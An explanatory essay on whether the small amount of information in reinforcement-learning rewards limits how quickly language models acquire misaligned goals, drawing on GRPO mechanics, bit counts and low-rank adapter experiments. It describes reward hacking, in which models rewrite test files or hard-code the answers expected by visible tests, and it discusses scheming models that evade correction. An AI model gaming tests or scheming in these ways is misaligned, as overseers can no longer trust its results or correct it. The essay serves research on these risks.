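# Does the small amount of information in rewards limit how fast reinforcement learning produces misaligned goals?

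## Rewards, bits and what it means for feedback to be the limit

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after a much larger phase of training on existing text. These models write one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and a single attempt may contain tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and code. The reward is often sparse, meaning that the algorithm receives only a pass or a fail at the end of the attempt.

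Scoring procedures are also imperfect, and a model can learn to earn reward in ways its developers did not want. Many researchers worry that training will do something worse and leave a model with an unintended goal, which would keep guiding its behaviour in situations far from the tasks where it formed. Whether the small amount of information in rewards slows the formation of such goals is a question about rates of learning, and stating it precisely requires a few technical concepts.

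### One training step on a coding task

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment in which a model must combine given numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. One file states the puzzle and leaves a blank for the answer, and a second file tests the answer. The reward is 1 if the test returns "True" and 0 otherwise. Because the model can edit both files, it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that everything passes. The test result is the proxy reward, which is used in training. The true reward is whether the arithmetic is right, which the researchers computed but withheld from training.

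Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one puzzle. Each attempt is called an episode, or rollout. Six fail, one passes by solving the puzzle and one passes by rewriting the test, so the average reward is 0.25. The algorithm then calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than average. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58.

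The algorithm then computes the policy gradient. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens. For each attempt, the algorithm finds the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make that attempt more probable. It multiplies this direction by the attempt's advantage and adds up the results over the group. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive line of code or an unimportant comment. The resulting update makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new attempts from the updated model.

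The update reinforced the honest solution and the rewritten test by the same amount, +1.73, because both received the same reward.

The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, so GRPO can reinforce some attempts only by discouraging others. With pass/fail rewards, a passing attempt's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to explain why rare successes weigh so heavily. One pass among 64 attempts gets an advantage of 7.9, whether it came from skill, luck or a trick, although GRPO caps how far a single update can shift a token's probability. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples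 more until the batch is full.

In the earlier phases of training, the model predicts each next token of a text it is given, and the algorithm corrects the prediction against the actual token. Pretraining uses existing text, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers that developers want the model to imitate. *DeepSeekMath* fits SFT and GRPO into one formula, in which both methods adjust the probability of tokens, weighted by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from outside the model and the coefficient is always 1, so every token provides new information about what to write. GRPO trains the model on text it wrote itself, so the only new information is the score.

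Rewards for language models come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a Fibonacci function that earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and this reward model then scores whole responses. Either way, the reward is usually one number per episode.

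### Counting the bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is likelier than the other, hearing it is less of a surprise, and on average the answer carries less. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p (the share of attempts that earn the reward), the average is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

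At a pass rate of 50%, a pass/fail reward carries an average of 1 bit per attempt. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Pass rate | Most information per episode, on average | Episodes per bit | Chance of any success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 | almost 100% |
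| 1% | 0.08 bits | 12 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 88 | 6% |

Reward bandwidth is the most information that the reward for one episode can carry. For pass/fail scoring, it is 1 bit. Partial credit raises the maximum. For example, a score from 0 to 10 for tests passed has eleven possible values, so it could carry up to 3.5 bits.

These are upper limits, and *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) cautions that a model may learn much less. Entropy measures how unpredictable a reward is, not how much it reveals. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for human comparisons. If people split evenly between two answers because they are barely paying attention, their labels have nearly maximal entropy but reveal almost nothing about which answer is better.

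It also matters what the bits are about. In the arithmetic puzzle, suppose that half of all attempts pass and half of the passes are fakes. The reward then carries one bit about whether the test passed, but only 0.31 bits about whether the model solved the puzzle, because a fail rules out a solution while a pass leaves the odds even. The 0.31 bits is the mutual information between the reward and solving the puzzle, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses mutual information to measure how much a proxy reward reveals about the true one.

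### Exploits, habits and goals

The attempt that rewrote the test is an exploit, a particular way of earning the proxy reward without doing the task. Researchers call this practice reward hacking. Some rewards can't be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a formal definition under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy above one that is actually better.

Models that learn to exploit one task can go on to exploit others in different ways. After training models on the arithmetic puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues gave them ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. The models cheated in a new way, by writing code that returned the answers the visible tests expected. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests used this cheat before any of this training, and 41% did after it. These figures are approximate,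 because another AI model labelled the solutions and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. The rise is still too large to be explained by labelling errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that exploiting persists in this way across several studies.

A misaligned goal is an unintended aim that guides behaviour across situations, including ones unlike training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a computation in the model that favours actions to the extent that it predicts they will bring about some outcome. This definition is deliberately minimal, so even "close every bracket you open" can qualify. Some motivations are dangerous because of the behaviour they produce once circumstances change. A model might rewrite tests because it aims at reward itself, because it has a long-term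 goal and needs to survive training to pursue it, or because it has learned a collection of narrow tricks. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that these motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. If the behaviour in training is identical, the rewards carry zero bits of information about which motivation produced it.

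Reward hacking, as Khalifa and colleagues study it, requires a loophole but not a hidden agenda. So a study that records when an exploit appears does not necessarily record when a goal appears.

### When feedback is the binding constraint

A constraint is binding if relaxing it alone would make learning faster. Feedback is therefore a binding constraint if the unintended goal would appear sooner when each reward carried more information, with the starting model, tasks, number of episodes and algorithm unchanged. If the goal would still appear at the same time, something else is limiting the speed of learning.

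To isolate the effect of bandwidth, the extra information has to concern the same proxy. Replacing pass/fail with the share of tests passed gives more information from the same tests. Hiring a reviewer to read the code would also add bits, but it would change what training rewards, and an exploit that the reviewer catches would spread more slowly because of that change, not because of the added bandwidth. Even partial credit changes what training rewards slightly, since honest partial solutions begin to receive some reward.

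The pace could also depend on what the model tries, because the algorithm cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which a group of attempts almost never includes a success. On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% when allowed sixteen tries at each. Exploits have dead zones too, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish training without some hacks that would have earned reward, because they never stumbled on them. A low base rate, meaning how often a behaviour appears before reinforcement learning starts, can hold back an exploit even when rewards are informative. If a model solves half its puzzles honestly and rewrites the test once in ten thousand attempts, each reward carries a full bit, but the exploit is almost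 never rewarded. This limit is easy to mistake for a shortage of bits because successes and information both become scarce at low pass rates.

How fast an exploit spreads also depends on how often the model solves the task as intended, because advantage is measured relative to the other attempts in the group. If seven attempts in a group of eight solve the puzzle and the eighth fakes it, all eight pass and the fake gets no advantage. If the other seven fail, the fake gets an advantage of 2.65. An exploit should therefore spread fastest where the task is hard to solve honestly. This fits what Khalifa and colleagues saw when they trained eight off-the-shelf models directly on the puzzles. Six never adopted hacking and got better at the arithmetic instead.

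A developer who gets few bits from each episode can run more episodes. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass through the set would mean about 9.2 million episodes. Pass/fail scoring would then provide at most 9.2 million bits, a little over a megabyte. Whether that is a lot depends on how large a change in the model it has to produce, and much of the disagreement is about the size of that change.

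The size of the change depends on the starting model. Khalifa and colleagues tested this directly by fine-tuning models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks, and then running reinforcement learning with a pass/fail test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not exploited the loophole without this fine-tuning, ended up hacking in 96% of its answers. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. Both runs used the same scoring rule, so the model's starting inclinations had kept it from the exploit. This is good evidence about an exploit, but it does not settle what limits the growth of a goal, or whether a richer reward would have sped up the hacking once the examples had introduced it.

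A second question is whether scarce feedback slows intended and unintended goals equally. Equal slowing would delay both without changing the balance between them, while unequal slowing would help determine which kind of goal a model ends up with. Suppose a model solves a task honestly once in a thousand attempts and fakes a solution once in a hundred. Faking earns ten times as many rewards from the start, and each reward makes it more frequent still. If the two rates were reversed, the same scarcity would protect the intended behaviour.

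There are three competing views on these questions. The first builds on estimates like the one the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, and holds that rewards carry too little information to change a model's goals very much, including towards unintended ones. The second draws on *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), and holds that a few relevant bits are enough because pretraining has already brought the model close to the rewarded behaviour. The third draws on *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, and holds that the shortage of information makes unintended goals more likely, because specifying what developers want takes far more bits than rewards supply, while many unintended goals already fit the rewards.

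## The view that scarce reward limits how far training can change a model's goals

The figures for how little information rewards supply hold up well, but the inference from them to a limit on how far training can change a model's goals is much shakier. The inference starts from pretraining, which leaves a model with knowledge, habits and inclinations from an enormous amount of text. If reinforcement learning then adds very little information, it seems natural to expect most of those inclinations to survive and any detailed new goal to form slowly. The figures come from work on what models can do, and that work makes no such inference about goals.

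### From three bits per token to less than one per million

The central estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in October 2025. Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining with how much it can learn from each token it writes during reinforcement learning.

GPT-3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and GPT-4 from about 100,000. Identifying one token among that many takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can gain at most roughly that much from seeing the next token. Some tokens are much more common than others, and once the model has learned their frequencies, the figure drops to about 11 bits. Context lowers it further, because the preceding text usually makes the next token fairly predictable. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

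As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which could hold 3 × 10¹³ bits (30 bits each), and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, which matches his pretraining figure. But *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token, so the pretraining figure might be fifteen times too high as a measure of what a model retains.

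Reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per token it writes. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a competition mathematics exam in its first version and about 23,000 in its May 2025 release. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length. A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. The figure may be lower still for long agent tasks. The evaluation group METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens of input and output on each task in one of its test suites. Ord guesses that a million of those might be output, which would mean less than 1 bit per million tokens written.

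| Feedback | Bits per token, at most | Gap to 3 bits | Gap to 0.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 30,000 times | 2,000 times |
| Long agent task, 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 | 3 million times | 200,000 times |

The million-token episode is a guess, but training episodes have been getting longer. In 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that builds training software, described training the open model GLM-5 on software-engineering tasks with sequences of up to 131,000 tokens. An episode of that length falls between Ord's two cases.

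### Why low pass rates make it worse

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model at most one bit per episode, and only when the model passes half the time. When the model rarely passes, it would learn much more per episode from ordinary imitation. Suppose the task is to name one correct token, and the model gives that token probability p. If a trainer shows it the answer, the model gains −log₂ p bits, which grows as p shrinks. If the trainer tells it only whether its guess was right, the average gain is the binary entropy of p, which shrinks towards zero as p does.

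| Chance of a correct guess | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass/fail, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

Pass/fail feedback provides as much information as a shown answer when the pass rate is 50%, and more when it is higher. The shortage of information at lower pass rates therefore looks tolerable on a chart with an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, but models do not move along that scale at a steady pace. Scaling laws, the regularities that relate performance to computing power, suggest that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about as much computation as the one before. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would take about as much as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

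Plotting a model's success rate on a logarithmic scale shows how the effort of training is distributed, because every tenfold rise takes up the same width. A model that starts with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 needs five tenfold rises to succeed every time, and pass/fail feedback is informative only during the last, from 10% to 100%.

Developers can make rewards more informative about the task itself by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time. This doesn't help training reinforce a disposition that the model almost never shows, but the obstacle there is the disposition's low base rate, which richer rewards would not raise.

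### How little room the learning takes up

If reinforcement learning delivers as little information as the bit count suggests, a very small part of the model should be able to hold everything the model learns from it. Thinking Machines tested this prediction.

The test used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. LoRA replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where B is a tall thin matrix, A is a short wide one and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model.

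The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH, rewarding correct answers. They chose Llama over Qwen because Qwen's pretraining included data that improved its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They compared adapters of various ranks with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, and tried a range of learning rates for each. The rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning.

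A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and harder dataset, gave the same result. Training progressed almost identically at every adapter size, and with both adapters and full fine-tuning, the model developed longer reasoning in which it backtracked and checked its work. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the company's training library, reports a smaller replication. Over 500 steps with SmolLM3-3B, the average training reward with a rank-1 adapter followed the curve for full fine-tuning.

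Supervised fine-tuning gave a different result. When Thinking Machines trained adapters to imitate example answers, the small ones kept up at first but then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. This contrast is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning put very different amounts of information into a model.

The arithmetic is consistent with this view. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so pass/fail rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest adapter has nearly ten times that many parameters. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. That is 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits.

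Even 320,000 bits is probably an overestimate. Suppose each problem has a single right answer and the reward reveals only whether an attempt matched it. The model's 32 attempts at a problem contain at most 32 different answers, and either one of these is right or none is, so there are at most 33 possible patterns of passes and fails. Telling 33 possibilities apart takes about 5 bits, so 10,000 problems yield at most about 50,000 bits.

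One might object that an update contains a number for every trainable parameter, and so must carry far more than a bit. Thinking Machines answer this with a short derivation. The update from one attempt is G = S × Adv. Here S is the direction that would make the attempt more probable, and Adv is the advantage. The algorithm computes S from the model and the text it wrote, without consulting the reward, so only the advantage can carry anything about the reward function R:

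I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

The left side is the mutual information between the update and the reward function, given everything that has happened in training so far. B is the number of distinct values the advantage can take. The bound does not depend on the model's size, because multiplying a long list of numbers by one score does not create more information about the reward function.

These experiments show that what the models learned about mathematics from reinforcement learning can be stored in few parameters. The rank-1 adapter learned as fast as full fine-tuning, so storage capacity was not what limited the speed of learning. But the experiments did not vary the amount of information in the reward, so they don't show whether a shortage of it limited how fast the models learned.

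### From capabilities to goals

To apply this to goals, suppose a pretrained model has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ of behaving as if it had some particular goal. An ideal learner would need about k bits of evidence for the goal to raise that probability to one half. If each episode supplies at most b relevant bits, this takes at least k/b episodes. At a tenth of a relevant bit per episode, a goal that needed a million bits would take 10 million episodes, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had.

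This view is an inference from work on capabilities, and it assumes that gradient descent updates perfectly on evidence. Formal lower bounds on learning need more careful assumptions. Still, the reasoning correctly implies that a detailed goal would form slowly if pretraining made it very improbable and the model could learn it only from rewards.

Another argument for this view is that rewards supply too small a share of the information in training to be likely to determine a model's goals. At 3 bits for each of 10¹³ tokens, pretraining offers about 3 × 10¹³ bits, more than five million times the most that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have received in rewards. But a source's share of the information is a poor guide to its influence. As Ord notes, much of what pretraining offers is nearly useless, like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas information about success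 at a task is almost always relevant to that task. A model could use millions of bits to store trivia and very few to determine whether it deceives its users.

A stronger argument about goals starts from Ord's explanation for the success of reinforcement learning. He hypothesises that scarce information limits a model's breadth but not its depth. DeepMind's Atari agents quickly became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. A misaligned goal has to guide behaviour across many situations, so it needs the breadth that Ord expects reinforcement learning to lack. On this account, rewards would produce specialised exploits much more readily than general aims.

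Ord's idea is attractive, but he offers it as a best guess, and it concerns skills. Dispositions may generalize more widely than skills. In Khalifa and colleagues' models, for example, cheating spread from arithmetic puzzles to programming. Language models also start with broad concepts that Atari agents lacked, and narrow training can act on those concepts.

Some writers who do discuss goals also think that the amount of reinforcement learning matters. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that, during training, a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught, so an AI trained this way would learn to avoid getting caught. But the essay extends this argument to future language models only "if their competence comes overwhelmingly from RL rather than from pretraining". That condition concerns where a model's abilities come from, and the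 number of bits in the rewards is at best a rough measure of this.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, is more sceptical. Turner does not find it plausible that scaling up pretraining and adding some light RLHF would produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in order to escape correction while it pursues aims of its own. Turner mainly argues against the counting argument for schemers. According to that argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because good behaviour in training serves nearly all such goals, whereas a model that values good behaviour for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. The conclusion is that schemers outnumber well-meaning models among the possible models that score highly, so training will probably find a schemer.

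Turner replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. A network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems could fit them with any of an astronomical number of functions, nearly all of which get other sums wrong, but real networks still learn to add. So counting the goals that fit the rewards does not show which goal training will reach, and anyone who predicts scheming has to explain why training would favour it.

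That seems right, but it doesn't support the bit count. Turner shares a conclusion with the scarcity view, but reaches it by showing that one argument for the opposite conclusion fails. Turner also describes reward as a tool for controlling updates to the model's parameters, and a single number used that way can cause a large change.

Critics replied that the essay had set aside the dangerous case, in which capable models train for a very long time on rich tasks, with rewards for outcomes, until they learn to pursue outcomes in many kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, since training for agency may well produce agency, but did not think it would lead to disaster by default. One critic considered a single round of preference training on fewer than 100,000 examples a clear case of light RLHF. At one bit per comparison, that provides at most 100,000 bits,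 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's budget was 53 times larger.

Developers have since built their methods around long training. Microsoft AI's (2026) report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 describes a reinforcement learning system designed for steady improvement over many thousands of steps. Models like this one receive much more reinforcement learning than light RLHF involves, so any limits on what light RLHF can do may not apply to them.

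### How much the arithmetic can bear

Developers can now run attempts quickly enough to make up for some of this scarcity. Prime Intellect's system, running on 28 server nodes, finishes each step of 256 attempts in under five minutes. At five minutes a step, it would process about 74,000 attempts a day. Smaller projects can finish with fewer attempts in total than larger ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each run took 200 steps of 512 attempts, which was enough for performance to level off.

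| Training run | Episodes | Most that pass/fail rewards could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, one subject | 102,400 | 13 kilobytes |
| Thinking Machines, MATH | 320,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| Prime Intellect's system, 30 days at five minutes a step | 2.2 million | 280 kilobytes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 670 kilobytes |

Developers can get more bits by running more episodes, but with diminishing returns. Microsoft AI describes its model's progress as log-linear, meaning that performance rises by equal amounts each time the number of steps multiplies by the same factor. If going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 produces a certain improvement, the next improvement of that size requires reaching 100,000.

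Each reward can also be made to carry more information. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Other learning methods could provide more information still. An agent that also learned to predict the error messages and test results it encounters would gain information from each one, so Thinking Machines suggest that the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradient methods.

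Zhu and colleagues' results hint at how much denser feedback helps. They trained a second copy of their model, the student, to match the first copy's token probabilities on text the student wrote, which gave the student feedback on every token. On mathematics, the student earned rewards about 10% higher than a model trained only on pass/fail results with the same very small adapter and the same number of steps. This improvement is small compared with the increase in feedback, which rose from one score per attempt to one for each of up to several thousand tokens. The comparison does not isolate the effect of bandwidth, because the first copy had already learned the task and the student was learning from its expertise. Also, once both models are doing well, a modest difference in reward can reflect a large difference in learning speed. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that learning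 speeds up in proportion to the number of bits in the feedback.

A model may learn less than the ceiling in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning, so this possibility does not by itself favour either side of Ord's comparison. But to close the gap between the two, models would have to retain less than one bit per million tokens of pretraining, which is hard to believe given their size relative to their training data.

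The ceilings also don't establish how much a model has to learn before its behaviour changes substantially. Zhu and colleagues compressed what their student had learned until it was on average 14,796 times smaller than the original adapter, and kept 84–97% of the first model's accuracy. They did this to prove a minimum accuracy on unseen problems, a guarantee that weakens as the description of the update gets longer. In three of the four subjects, the description's length lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 7–8 percentage points, which by their formula corresponds to an update of very roughly 6,000 bits, or less than a kilobyte. An update of this size was enough to raise the guaranteed accuracy 9–51% above the starting model's. Other researchers have trained as few as 13 parameters with good results.

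A large change in skill can therefore take few bits, and the arithmetic doesn't rule out the same for goals. A page of English has about 650 tokens. At 3 bits per token, picking that page out from all the others a model might expect takes about 2,000 bits. Prime Intellect's system could collect that many pass/fail bits in eight steps, or forty minutes. Collecting them from real rewards would take longer, because few rewards carry a full bit and fewer still carry a bit about the goal in question. But the margin is wide, since a month of training at one bit per reward would collect about a thousand times as many bits as the page requires.

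The scarcity view is therefore most convincing for goals that would take far more than a page to explain to the model, because they depend on concepts or values that pretraining never taught it. It is much less reassuring about a goal such as "make the tests pass by any means", which the model could already understand from a single sentence. The derivation from Thinking Machines has the same gap, because it limits how much information an update can contain about the reward function but not how much the update changes the model. One bit is enough to choose between two behaviors the model already knows, and that choice can affect everything it does afterwards.

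## The view that few bits are enough because pretraining supplies the goal

Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely ways of responding to a coding task, and the reward favours one of them. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the list, so ten well-chosen answers, or 10 bits, are enough to identify that response. In general, an ideal learner needs log₂(1/p) bits to pick out a behaviour that had probability p after pretraining.

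The scarcity view uses the same formula, in which a goal with probability 2⁻ᵏ takes about k bits to learn. The two views differ on how large k is for the goals that people worry about.

Specifying the behaviour to a learner with no prior knowledge would take far more bits. Suppose that rewriting a test file takes 200 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes nearly 16 bits to specify, so the edit takes about 3,100 bits for just one wording in one file. Pretraining already supplies the information about what a test file is and what code would make it pass, so rewards don't have to. Rewards don't have to determine the wording either, because p is the combined probability of every edit that works.

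### Where the ideal learner misleads

An ideal learner can use each bit of feedback to rule out half of its remaining options. But a model in training only gets feedback on whether each attempt passed, so it needs far more attempts to learn a rare behaviour than the number of bits suggests.

| Probability of the behaviour | Bits needed to pick it out | Average attempts until it first appears |
|---|---|---|
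| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

If a behaviour is a thousand times rarer in the starting model, selecting it takes only 10 more bits of information, but reinforcement learning takes a thousand times longer to find it, because each reward carries less information when successes are scarcer. Learning theorists study this dependence on the starting model as "coverage".

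Training also makes imperfect use of each success. If only one behaviour can earn the reward, an ideal learner can identify it from one success. A policy gradient algorithm only makes the successful attempt somewhat more likely, and can't reinforce the behaviour further until the model produces it again.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats the behaviour as a single choice. Suppose a model rewrites tests once in a thousand attempts on each of a hundred kinds of task. If a single inclination causes all of this, about 10 bits could be enough to strengthen it everywhere, but if the hundred tendencies are independent, about 1,000 bits would be needed. A goal guides behaviour across situations, so the selection argument applies to goals only if pretraining has linked the relevant behaviours. The spread of cheating from arithmetic puzzles to programming in Khalifa and colleagues'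 models suggests that it sometimes does, and experiments on broad misalignment after narrow training are also relevant.

Researchers can estimate p for a behaviour by sampling from the model, but they can't do this for a goal, because several goals may produce the same behaviour. Any figure for how many bits reinforcement learning would need to produce a misaligned goal is therefore a guess.

### Why a small amount of feedback can go a long way

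Reinforcement learning can take a strong language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within hundreds or thousands of steps, and improvements sometimes appear within ten. Ten steps of pretraining provide far more bits but achieve nothing comparable. Proponents of the selection view explain this with a point Ord also makes: the information in rewards is about the task itself, while most of the information in pretraining is not.

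*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the scores are the only new information in a model's attempts, but that they help separate what matters in the text from what doesn't.

Suppose a model checks its units more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but uses a stock opening phrase equally often in both. The updates that favour the phrase and those that discourage it roughly cancel, while the updates that favour checking units add up. After N attempts, the useful part of the total update grows in proportion to N and the random part in proportion to √N, so a hundred times as many attempts makes the useful part ten times larger relative to the random part. Supervised fine-tuning on a correct answer has no score to distinguish the two habits, so it teaches the opening phrase along with the unit check.

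Proponents add that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. If this is generally true, the objective matters more than the amount of feedback. But policy gradients also use failed attempts, which this kind of imitation discards, and that could explain some of the difference.

The same account explains why reinforcement learning was so slow for agents that started from nothing. An Atari agent had to learn from the score how to interpret the screen and control the game, and it needed far more play than a person. People start with a lifetime of experience in seeing and acting, and language models similarly start with what they learned in pretraining.

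All this assumes that the reward measures what the developers want. If it doesn't, the bits are just as focused, but on the proxy.

### Training thirteen numbers

If rewards only have to select among existing behaviours, a very small change to the model should be able to hold the result. The smallest adapter that Thinking Machines tested had about 3 million parameters. Morris and colleagues developed a method called TinyLoRA that can reduce this to one. It replaces each weight matrix W with

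W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and describe the main directions in which it transforms its input. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the layers can share. Each number therefore adjusts a random combination of patterns that the model already contains.

The update consists of 13 parameters of 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, on the 7,500 word problems in GSM8K. They sampled four attempts per problem and went through the set three times. The rewards for these 90,000 attempts could carry up to 90,000 bits, of which the update could retain at most 208.

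| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that imitation uses up capacity on irrelevant details. However, the methods differed in more than their objective, because supervised fine-tuning used answers from outside the model while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that imitating the model's own outputs might give different results.

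The starting accuracy in this experiment is uncertain. The paper gives 76% in this comparison, but 88.2% for the same model and test in a table covering six benchmarks. The 88.2% comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which lists an identical row of scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model without instruction training. The table's scores for full training also come from that base model, so they are a poor comparison for the instruction-tuned one. The 76% is the right baseline for comparing the two training methods, because both sets of runs start from it, but the paper does not explain why it is so low.

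The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the model's own developers, gives much better results for the unmodified model. It reports 91.6% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, slightly above the model's score with 13 trained parameters. On MATH, a harder set of problems, it reports 75.5%, while the 13-parameter version scored 74.6% on MATH500, a sample of 500 of those problems. Differences in prompts and scoring can easily change such results. Training the 13 parameters may therefore have done little more than restore performance that the model already showed under other test conditions. If so, the result is weak evidence that a model can learn to reason from a 26-byte update, but good evidence that a tiny update can select an ability the model already has.

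Two of the paper's other findings also favour selection. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as comparable Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would leave less to learn from rewards.

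The reduction is not always so large. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the average improvement from full training across six benchmarks, although training 392 recovered 70%. Finding a small update can also take a lot of searching. Training the 13 numbers took 90,000 attempts, and Zhu and colleagues trained their compressed student with help from a copy that had already learned the task.

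### Learning from one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead reduced the training data to a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on this problem raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 72.8%, almost matching the 73.6% it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included this one.

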